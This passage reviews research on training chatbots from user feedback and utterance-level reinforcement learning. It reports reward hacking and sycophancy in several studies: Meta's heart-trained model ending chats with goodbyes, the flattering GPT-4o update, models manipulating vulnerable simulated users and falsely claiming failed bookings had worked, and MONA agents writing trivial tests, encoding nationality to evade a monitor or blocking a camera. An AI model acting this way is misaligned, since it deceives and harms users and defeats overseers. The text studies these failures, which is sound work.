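This method selects replies without changing the chatbot's weights, so it is not reinforcement learning, though Irvine and colleagues call it a first step towards it. Selection also limits the damage a bad reward can do. If 1% of the replies the chatbot writes contain an annoying habit, choosing from four can raise the habit's share of sent replies to about 4% at most. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it changes what the chatbot writes.

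The researchers tested three reward models on new users for thirty days. The table shows changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| The reward model predicted that | Chat length | Requests for a different reply | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation would continue | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| The user would not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
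| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The label that lengthened chats the most raised user retention the least. The errors in the last column are about ±4.5 points, so the second and third rows may not really differ. Length was also a poor guide to a better measure in the VHRL study, where the bot with the longest chats got the worst ratings.

Star ratings were less useful. About 84% of them were four stars, and a reward model that predicted them had no clear effect on chat length. User behaviour also depends on things other than the quality of a reply. Delaying every reply by one second shortened chats by 3%.

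Retention is a stronger measure than chat length, but it still measures engagement. Someone may return because the chats are fun, because they are lonely or out of habit, and all three count equally towards retention. Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether users were better off.

### Meta: training on hearts

Two years later, Meta changed the model's weights as well. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart reaction that people can add to the Meta AI chatbot's replies. They argue that paid annotators follow written guidelines and may not share everyday users' priorities.

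Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart. The researchers collected a million examples, a tenth of which had a heart, and trained a network to predict the probability of a heart from the reply and up to ten earlier turns. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. In each round, the model wrote four replies per prompt and learned from the best, with a KL penalty. All three versions used a weight of 0.7 for the helpfulness reward and 0.3 for the safety reward, and differed only in the weight on hearts.

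In the live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| | No reward for hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score (offline) | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain amounts to about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The 95% interval for the smaller gain is about 1% to 19%, assuming that messages are independent. The true uncertainty is larger because one enthusiastic user can give many hearts.

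The model's goodbyes were reward hacking. People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, so the model learned to end conversations. It answered one greeting with "It was nice chatting with you," and when a user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without hearts. When a user said they were unhappy, the higher-scoring reply offered a list of resources instead of asking "What's on your mind?"

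Saying goodbye is the opposite of what the VHRL question reward taught a bot to do. Chai's continuation label penalises goodbyes and Meta's hearts reward them, although both companies wanted people to enjoy the chat. Both biases come from when users tend to give the signal.

Han and colleagues write that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score. The version with the smaller weight is a better compromise. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when a reply is also helpful enough, which is similar to the conditional reward in *GDPO*.

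Two findings had supported the use of hearts as a reward. Users who gave hearts to a share of replies ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. This may only mean that people who like the product both give hearts and come back. The predicted rate of hearts also had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. Meta had not trained any of those versions directly on hearts, so the correlation may not hold for versions that are.

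### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

Meta's researchers avoided training directly on user engagement and approval because of their experience with the company's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports on 15 successive versions of the model, eight of them released between August 2024 and April 2025. The model's main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies.

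The researchers also trained networks to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with an emoji or give written feedback. They judged the predictions unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, for four reasons.

- Users often give no thumbs-up to an early clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so the network prefers long answers to questions.
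- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, where "thank you" and "good night" are common.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative reactions. The network can score the kind of conversation and ignore the reply.
- A user who was already pleased by earlier turns is more likely to react well to the next reply, whatever it says.

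They used two of the predictions, continuation and thumbs-up, only to help rank sampled replies from which the model then learned by imitation.

Each release went through a seven-day live test with two measures. Breadth is the average share of periods in which a user engaged at all, and depth is the average amount of engagement among users who engaged. Depth alone can mislead. If 50 people use a chatbot for an average of ten minutes and the ten who use it for two minutes leave, the average rises to twelve minutes although nobody has become more interested. Seven of the eight releases improved on both measures, by up to 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth.

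Version 12 was the exception. The reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on public conversations, well above the usual 50–65%, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. In the live test, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9%. Emoji use had also jumped. Gao and colleagues had measured the same rise and fall in the laboratory. In response, Nie and colleagues aimed to keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%. The next three versions did better, though three releases are too few to show that the limit was the reason.

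Removing a bias from the reward model did not always remove it from the chatbot. In one experiment, researchers deleted all emojis before scoring, so emojis could not earn reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the model copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

Meta has since also used user behaviour to choose which versions of an assistant to test live. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether a user would start a new session within six hours. This prediction is not part of the training reward. They checked it on 113 comparisons from eight later experiments, and the raw prediction got the direction of the effect wrong in 31 of them. After they calibrated it against the results of earlier experiments, it made no such errors, and its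 F1 score (which reflects both missed effects and false alarms) rose from 34% to 81%.

The raw errors are a reason for caution about using predicted return as a reward for single replies. The calibrated score is safer because a live test still follows. But choosing the best of many versions by predicted engagement still optimises for engagement, and the live test also measures engagement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

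A live test can only catch faults that affect what it measures. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

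The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes the ratings probably amplified the shift towards flattery, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

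OpenAI gives no reward weights, but a made-up example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the main reward scores a frank reply 0.2 points above a flattering one, and the thumbs reward scores the flattering reply 0.5 points higher. The flattering reply gets the higher combined score once the thumbs reward has more than about 29% of the total weight. If its share starts at 10% and three changes each add the equivalent of 8 percentage points, any one of them raises it only to 18%, but all three raise it to 34%, enough for the flattering reply to be preferred.

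The company's checks missed the problem for different reasons.

| Check | Result | Why it missed the flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Generally good | None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy |
| Live test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | Thumbs, preferences and usage also go up when people enjoy flattery |
| Expert testers | Some felt the model was "slightly" off | OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results from users |

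The live test was the weakest safeguard because it used the same kind of signal as the new reward. If users give flattery a thumbs-up in training, they will also favour it in the test.

OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model reads before each chat) late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day. It promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when live tests look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

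OpenAI called this explanation of its own mistake an early assessment. The withdrawal and the new reward are documented, but OpenAI's account includes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it does not establish how much of the flattery came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Harm aimed at a few users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used a simulation to isolate the effect of approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by current standards that its developers had already trained to be safe, and rewarded it only with thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the training method KTO made replies with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely.

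| Simulated setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a tool that always fails | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | A good short-term experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
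| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in larger models from another family, Gemma 2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

In the first experiments, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy-style talk. The researchers then divided the users into two groups. Most had backgrounds suggesting independence and approved of sound advice. The rest, as few as 2% of users, seemed gullible or dependent on the chatbot and approved when it encouraged harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to tell the groups apart and encouraged harmful behaviour only in the vulnerable group, even when the background did not state that the person was gullible.

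A simple numerical example shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose independent users give sound advice a reward of 0.9 and encouragement 0.1, while vulnerable users give sound advice 0.3 and encouragement 0.9.

| Strategy | Average reward when 2% of users are vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 0.888 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.116 |
| Sound advice for most, encouragement for the vulnerable | 0.900 |

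A model that could not tell users apart would give sound advice, because encouraging everyone would greatly reduce its reward. If it can tell them apart, treating them differently raises the average reward by only 0.012, but it loses nothing by doing so. Someone reading a random sample of the conversations would find that 98% of them were fine.

Williams and colleagues tried two main defences. One was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the data. It improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which made the model look safer than it was. These tests were already poor at detecting the problem, as the trained model scored no differently from the original when 2% of users were vulnerable.

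The other defence used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before the model could learn from them. This often helped, but no version of the filter worked well everywhere. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model then learned a subtler tactic that the filter missed. It avoided a thumbs-down by talking people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

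Williams and colleagues wrote the rules by which simulated users gave approval, so the experiment shows what training does if some people reward harmful replies and the model can recognise them, but not how many real users behave this way. Each conversation also had only one or two replies from the model, and the researchers describe the advice setting as unrealistic. The result is most worrying for chatbots that remember past conversations, since memory gives a model more information for recognising people.

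### What agreeable chatbots do to people

Experiments with volunteers can test whether people prefer replies that serve them badly. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first found that 11 language models approved of users' actions or plans 49% more often, on average, than people did. When given 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

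They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and morally acceptable or as unreasonable and unacceptable. A preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the differences in people's ratings afterwards.

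| Rating | Agreeable chatbot compared with critical one |
|---|---|
| Belief that they had been in the right | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −10% |
| Quality of the chatbot's replies | +9% |
| Trust in the chatbot's ability | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +13% |

A company that trained on any of the last three ratings would therefore favour the chatbot that made people less willing to repair their relationships. People also called the agreeable chatbot objective about as often as they did the critical one, so they may not discount its praise.

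An important limit of the comparison is that the critical chatbot was instructed to disapprove rather than to be balanced. Some of the difference may come from people disliking it or being wrongly persuaded that they were at fault. In the other two experiments, where people imagined themselves in a conflict, outside readers had at least agreed that the person was at fault. The study also measured people's intentions after one conversation, not whether they apologised.

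*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) reports a longer experiment that adds the missing neutral chatbot. It randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a flattering chatbot, a challenging one, a neutral one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it in 12 sessions over three weeks, and 84% of them completed every session. Flattery made dealing with other people seem harder and less rewarding. Neither a thumbs-up nor a return visit would reveal this effect, and a return visit might even result from it, if people go back to the chatbot because their friends have come to seem like hard work.

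There is similar but only correlational evidence from real use. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. Users rated conversations that could undermine a person's judgement or control over their life more favourably than average. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply, so they may have preferred the topics or the help they received.

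### Choosing and benefiting

There are still strong reasons to learn from users. Annotators judge conversations that are not their own, and a simulated user may behave nothing like a real one. User data comes from the people the chatbot is meant to serve, in quantities that no annotation budget could match. It also helps developers find real failures, since OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. And a developer who overrides what users choose must decide on their behalf what is good for them.

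Users disagree about flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed discussions of ChatGPT's tendency to agree with people. In about 9% of them, users expressed serious concerns, such as that constant validation could encourage someone to cut off friends and family. Some had lost confidence in their own work after realising that the praise meant little. Others valued the support and used the chatbot as an accessible form of therapy. A reward that penalised warmth indiscriminately would make the chatbot worse for them.

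The strongest objection to approval as a reward is that people give it before they know the consequences of a reply. Their reaction is good evidence of whether the reply was rude or missed the question, but not of whether its advice will damage a friendship, which they cannot yet know. Approval is therefore more useful for detecting bad replies than for choosing among pleasant ones. Chai's star ratings fit this pattern, since using predictions of three or more stars lengthened chats by about 10%, while using predictions of the full four added almost nothing.

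Asking users some weeks later whether the conversations had helped would come closer to measuring benefit. Such answers are slow and expensive to collect, and too few to train on directly, but a company could use them to decide whether to release a model. The live tests that Chai, Meta and OpenAI describe relied instead on chat length, reactions, stated preferences and continued use.

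## Utterance-level learning in large language models, 2024–2026

Users give a heart or a thumbs-up to a single reply, and most reward models also score one reply at a time. Training on such scores gives little credit to a reply whose benefit comes later, such as a question whose answer lets the chatbot give better advice three turns on. Since 2024, several groups have returned to treating each utterance as one step in a longer plan, this time with large language models. The upper level of the hierarchy in VHRL was a manager that chose a latent vector, but in most of the newer methods it is a critic, a network that estimates how much future reward a whole reply will bring.

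Such critics are still uncommon. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, most current methods have no critic and assign credit directly from the final result of each sampled text, and methods that learn values remain largely unexplored.

### ArCHer: a critic for whole replies

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) splits the problem into two levels. At the upper level, an action is a whole utterance $u$, and the state $s$ is the conversation so far. At the lower level, an action is one token $y_i$ of that utterance. Training repeats three updates.

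1. **Value of a reply.** The critic's estimate $Q(s,u)$ is the return it expects after reply $u$. For each recorded turn, with reward $r$ and next state $s'$, training reduces
$$\big(Q(s,u) - r - \gamma\,\bar V(s')\big)^2.$$
2. **Value of a state.** $V(s)$ is the return the critic expects before the chatbot has chosen a reply. The language model writes new replies to a recorded conversation, and training reduces the average over those replies of
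$$\big(V(s) - \bar Q(s,u)\big)^2.$$
3. **Policy.** The advantage $A(s,u) = Q(s,u) - V(s)$ measures how much better a reply is than the model's usual reply in that state. The language model's weights then change by
$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,A(s,u)\sum_i \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y_i\mid s, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1}).$$

The bars mark copies of the critic that change more slowly, which steadies the targets.

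Suppose a chatbot playing Twenty Questions loses one point per turn until it guesses the word, and the critic estimates that it will lose nine more, so $V(s) = -9$. The chatbot asks "Is it alive?", and the critic values the state after the answer at −6. With no discounting, the target for that question is $-1 - 6 = -7$, and its advantage is 2. After a wild guess of "teapot", the critic might value the state at −8.8, which gives a target of −9.8 and an advantage of −0.8. The update makes the words of the useful question more probable, although it earned −1, the same reward as any other question.

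The 2019 Q-learning chatbots had to find the highest estimate among 20,000 possible next words. Searching all possible utterances in the same way is infeasible, and ArCHer avoids it because its $V$ averages only over replies that the language model generates. Zhou and colleagues also train two copies of the critic and use the lower estimate, much as the 2019 group used the lowest of five.

The critic also passes rewards back one turn at a time, not one word at a time. Zhou and colleagues found in their experiments that a word-level offline method needed more than ten days to converge on one task. They also proved that the worst-case error bound is about $\gamma\sqrt{L}$ times larger for a word-level critic, where $L$ is the maximum number of tokens in an utterance. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $L = 64$, the factor is 7.6.

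### A critic in place of a manager

VHRL trained its manager and worker with one loss, while ArCHer has a separate loss for each part.

| | VHRL | ArCHer |
|---|---|---|
| Upper level | A policy that picks a vector $z$ | A critic that values a finished reply |
| Upper-level loss | $-\alpha R^m \ln p(z\mid s)$ | Squared errors of $Q$ and $V$ |
| Word-level loss | $-\beta R^w \ln \pi(u\mid z,s)$ | $-A(s,u)\ln \pi(u\mid s)$ |
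| Source of the credit | The return of one simulated conversation | An estimate learned from all recorded turns |
| Role during a chat | Picks a new $z$ for every reply | None |

ArCHer is hierarchical only in its value estimate. Every word in a reply gets the same advantage, so the policy update is ordinary utterance-level REINFORCE with a learned advantage in place of the return. The model doesn't choose a plan separately from the words, so the loss has no term for that choice.

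The critic's main benefit is that it assigns credit more steadily. If a chatbot asks a good question and then ruins the conversation two turns later, VHRL's update penalises the question, but a critic trained on many similar conversations can still give the question a high value. The critic can also learn from conversations that older versions of the chatbot held, while REINFORCE needs new ones after each change to the policy.

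ArCHer can only reinforce replies that word-by-word sampling happens to produce, whereas VHRL can vary the whole reply at once by drawing a different vector. This limitation probably matters less for a large language model, which already writes varied and coherent replies, than it did for the small networks of 2019. The ArCHer experiments included no latent-variable method, so they do not show which kind of hierarchy learns better.

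### Guessing games, shopping and bargaining

Zhou and colleagues wanted tasks with delayed rewards and quick, reliable scoring. They left out several dialogue and tutoring tasks because these needed costly user studies or had scores that did not directly measure success. They chose Twenty Questions with 157 possible words (and an easier version with ten), a game of guessing one of 100 cities, a text-based detective game, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. The policy was GPT-2 with about 100 million parameters, so the results are now dated.

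ArCHer clearly outperformed three alternatives on every task except the detective game, where it matched the best of them. The alternatives were PPO, imitation of the best 10% of recent attempts, and CHAI, an earlier method in which an utterance-level critic picks the best of five replies from a fixed model. CHAI improved faster at first but levelled off, as methods that choose from a list of replies usually do. On WebShop, GPT-2 trained with ArCHer beat GPT-3.5 prompted with expert-written instructions.

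The best-known result is that ArCHer needed about a hundredth as much data as PPO in Twenty Questions. ArCHer reached an average return of −17 after fewer than 1,000 samples, while PPO needed more than 100,000. A return of −17 is still poor, since a player who never guesses the word scores −20.

An offline test on the same game showed, as work in 2019 had, that an utterance-level critic overvalues replies that the recorded data does not cover. A policy trained only to maximise the critic's estimates on a fixed set of recorded games scored −20, while plain imitation scored −16.8. Adding an imitation term to the policy raised its score to −15.3, and a version that imitated recorded replies in proportion to their estimated advantage scored −14.1.

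Later methods changed what the critic learns from. *SWEET-RL* (2025) gives the critic information during training that the chatbot never receives, and reports gains of six percentage points on collaborative programming and web-design tasks. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) trains an utterance-level critic on single recorded steps instead of complete conversations.

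In *Iterative Policy Optimization*, Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) tested whether looking ahead helps. Their method, IterPO, is simpler than ArCHer. It trains a network to predict a conversation's final return from one reply and its context, as one would train a reward model, then uses that prediction as the reward in ordinary single-reply GRPO. After each round, the new policy holds 400 conversations to provide fresh data. Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model negotiated in six settings, and only one copy learned. The table gives discounted returns on new scenarios, averaged over three training runs.

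| Negotiation | Before training | GRPO, each turn separate | ArCHer (offline version) | IterPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling an item | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Splitting money | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Dividing objects | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Dividing camping supplies | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Project alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

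Looking ahead made a clear difference in the alliance talks, which covered five issues, but almost none when price was the only issue. ArCHer beat the short-sighted learner in only three of the six settings, so an utterance-level critic does not guarantee better planning. In the object-dividing and job-offer talks, IterPO's policy learned to concede on issues worth little to it in return for gains on others. It also revealed its own priorities less often.

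### VETTA: credit for replies and for words

ArCHer gives every word of a reply the same credit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, published in October 2026, estimate credit at both levels with one small critic. The critic reads the conversation and the reply once and has two outputs: a value $V^{\text{turn}}$ before the reply begins, and a value $V^{\text{tok}}$ before each token. From each output the program works out advantages step by step, starting from the end of the conversation:

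$$A_i = \delta_i + \gamma\lambda A_{i+1}, \qquad \delta_i = r_i + \gamma V_{i+1} - V_i.$$

Here $i$ counts turns for one set of advantages and tokens for the other, and $\lambda$ sets how far later surprises carry back. The program then combines them. For token $j$ of reply $k$,

$$A_{k,j} = A^{\text{turn}}_k + \alpha\big(A^{\text{tok}}_{k,j} - \overline{A^{\text{tok}}_k}\big),$$

where the bar is the average over the tokens of that reply. Suppose a reply has a turn advantage of 0.2 and three tokens with advantages of 0.9, 0.3 and 0. Their average is 0.4, so with $\alpha = 1$ the combined values are 0.7, 0.1 and −0.2. PPO then makes the last token less probable even though the reply as a whole did well. Subtracting the average means that the turn value alone decides the reply's average credit.

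Chen and colleagues tested the method on household tasks described in text (ALFWorld), WebShop, a box-pushing puzzle (Sokoban) and simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld). The models had 7 billion parameters, or 3 billion for the puzzle.

| Task | VETTA | Best alternative | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 95.5% | 94.3% | 77.6% |
| WebShop | 76.0% | 75.2% | 66.1% |
| ScienceWorld | 52.2% | 50.7% | 38.1% |
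| Sokoban, reward only at the end | 84.9% | 78.1% | 28.7% |
| Sokoban, frequent rewards | 80.7% | 78.7% | 60.9% |

Turn-PPO, which gives credit only to whole replies, was the best alternative except on WebShop. Most of the gain over GRPO therefore does not require word-level credit. The lead was larger with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, about six percentage points on both ALFWorld and WebShop.

The ablations on WebShop used that smaller model and changed only the credit that the policy received.

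| Credit | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Turn and centred token advantages (VETTA) | 72.8% |
| Token advantages only | 67.4% |
| Turn advantages only | 59.8% |
| Both, added without centring | 55.0% |

How the two levels are combined evidently matters, since adding them did worse than using either one alone. But a critic trained only on turn values, with turn credit alone, reached 68.0%, only about five points below VETTA. Separate critics for the two levels scored 58.4%, and a shared critic with a single output scored 65.0%.

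The critic kept only the first two of the language model's 28 layers. It did better than the full-depth version and cut the time spent on the critic by 87% on ALFWorld and 91% on WebShop.

The small differences may be unreliable because the published error ranges come from sampling the same trained model three times, which leaves out variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ by task, from 0.25 to 3.

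### Preferences between whole conversations

Training a critic still requires a reward, which a guessing game supplies automatically. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) deals with conversations that have no such score. Its method uses a judge who compares two complete conversations with the same starting point. A judge comparing single replies may prefer a direct answer over a clarifying question, because they cannot know what the question would have led to.

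Preferences do not always fit a single score. A judge may prefer conversation A to B, B to C, and C to A. The researchers therefore looked for a policy that no other policy beats on average:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Their algorithm, MTPO, improves a policy by comparing its conversations with others of its own. The value $Q(s,u)$ of a reply is the probability that the finished conversation will win such a comparison, minus a KL penalty for the rest of the conversation. MTPO provably converges to a policy of the form

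$$\pi^*(u\mid s) \propto \mu(u\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,u)/\alpha\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the original model and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. This is the same formula as for a single reply with a KL penalty, with the prospects of the whole conversation in place of the immediate reward.

In the main experiment, a teacher model explained a topic to a simulated student who liked to learn in a particular way, such as through discussion. Gemini Ultra, a large Google model, judged which lesson was better. The table shows how often it preferred the best version of MTPO across 1,000 conversations.

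| Compared with | 770 million parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 91% | 96% |
| Reward model for single replies | 72% | 93–95% |
| Reward model for whole conversations | 71% | 86% |

(For the range, the two published win rates add up to 102%.)

The reward model for whole conversations beat the one for single replies by 55% to 45% with the smaller teacher and by 82% to 18% with the larger one. The single-reply method still did worse when the judge was shown how the conversation would continue after each reply. Shani and colleagues suggest that such forecasts go out of date as the policy changes.

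The lessons in this experiment have no outcome that can be checked, which makes it closer to open-domain dialogue than the games are. Despite the paper's title, no person gave any feedback. Gemini Ultra supplied the training preferences and judged the final comparison, and the researchers say their goal was to match its preferences. The result shows that the method is good at optimising for a judge's preferences over whole conversations, whatever those preferences are.

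### CollabLLM: simulating the next few turns

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, did test their model on people. They estimate a reply's later effects by simulating them, with no critic. After the model writes a reply $m_j$ at turn $j$, GPT-4o-mini plays the user and the conversation continues for a few turns. The reward is the average score of the resulting conversations:

$$\text{MR}(m_j) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{future turns}}\big[R^*(\text{conversation so far},\, m_j,\, \text{future turns})\big].$$

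The score $R^*$ adds up success at the task, a penalty for length, and a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was.

In one example, a user asks for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply provides a program immediately, based on several wrong guesses about what the user wants, while another asks about those details. A judge of single replies preferred the program, but the question scored better when later turns were simulated, because it led to a correct program two turns later.

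Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on three tasks with simulated users. The table compares the original model, the same model instructed to ask questions, and the version trained on pairs of better and worse replies it wrote during training.

| Task | Original | Instructed | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing (similarity to the target article) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Coding (programs that pass the tests) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
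| Mathematics (correct answers) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

Scores for interactivity rose much more, from 46 to 92 on the writing task, but a language model's rating of engagement was also part of the reward. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, up from 16% before training. It also became worse at recognising clear questions, answering 72% of them directly, down from 90%.

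In the user study, 201 crowdworkers each wrote a document over at least eight turns with one of the three assistants. About 57% of those using the trained model gave their document a top rating (9–10 out of 10), compared with 39% of those using the original. Users of the trained model also finished 10.4% sooner than users of the original and 15.6% sooner than users of the instructed model. One complained that the assistant asked for information they had already given.

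The time saved is useful evidence because a chatbot that merely kept people talking would have taken up more of their time. The result also complicates Suh and colleagues' later finding that training with a role-playing simulator brought real users no benefit. CollabLLM also used a role-playing simulator, but its reward included success at a defined task, which may explain why the training helped. Success is harder to measure in casual conversation, which has no target article for comparison.

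### Does planning ahead make exploitation worse?

A better estimate of long-term reward helps a chatbot earn more of whatever its designers chose to reward. Suppose a chatbot gets one point for every further message from the user. A full answer to a question brings two more messages on average, while a teasing half-answer brings five. A learner that counts only the next message has no reason to favour teasing, since the user will probably reply either way. An accurate utterance-level critic values the half-answer at 5 and the full answer at 2, so training makes teasing more common. Jiang and colleagues designed IterPO for repeated rounds of live testing, with outcomes such as purchases as the reward, but the same algorithm would work unchanged with time spent chatting as the reward.

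Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested the effect of planning directly, though not in conversation. They trained models on the same rewards using ordinary reinforcement learning, which credits each step with later rewards as well as its own, and using their method, MONA, which credits each step only with its own. Some of the step rewards reflected an overseer's view of whether the step would be useful later, so models trained with MONA still had some long-term guidance.

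In one task, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The ordinary learner wrote correct but trivial tests, many with the same answer, which made the second step easy. It earned more reward than the short-sighted learner, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. In a second task, a model summarised a loan application and then decided on it from the summary alone. The reward favoured decisions based on nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. Unlike the short-sighted learner, the ordinary learner conveyed nationality through the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for some nationalities.

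In a small grid world, the researchers varied how far ahead the agent planned. The agent earned a point for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected this. The agent could score twice by first blocking the camera with one box. Agents that planned further ahead found this trick more often. However, when the overseer's guidance was poor, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the task at all.

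In one variation, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's opinion of a loan summary with the result of simulating the decision that followed, and the hidden use of nationality returned. CollabLLM's reward also comes from simulated outcomes, so flaws in its scoring would probably pass to the trained model in the same way.

Short-sighted training would not fix most of the exploits found in chatbots so far, because a flattering reply or an early goodbye earns its reward immediately. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method cannot prevent flattery of this kind. Multi-turn training does not remove such habits either, as Baldo and colleagues found with their counselling chatbot.

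*Stabilizing Long-term Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning with Gated Rewards* (2025) reports related evidence from tool-using agents, in which the reward summed over many steps kept rising while the reward for the final outcome fell. The experiment did not vary the planning horizon. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) suggests that reward hacking may be worse over longer interactions, but leaves the question to future work.

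No published experiment appears to have varied how far ahead an open-domain chatbot plans and then asked people to rate the conversations. IterPO's comparison with a short-sighted learner would suit such an experiment, which could train the chatbots on a reward such as chat length and test them on people's own judgements.
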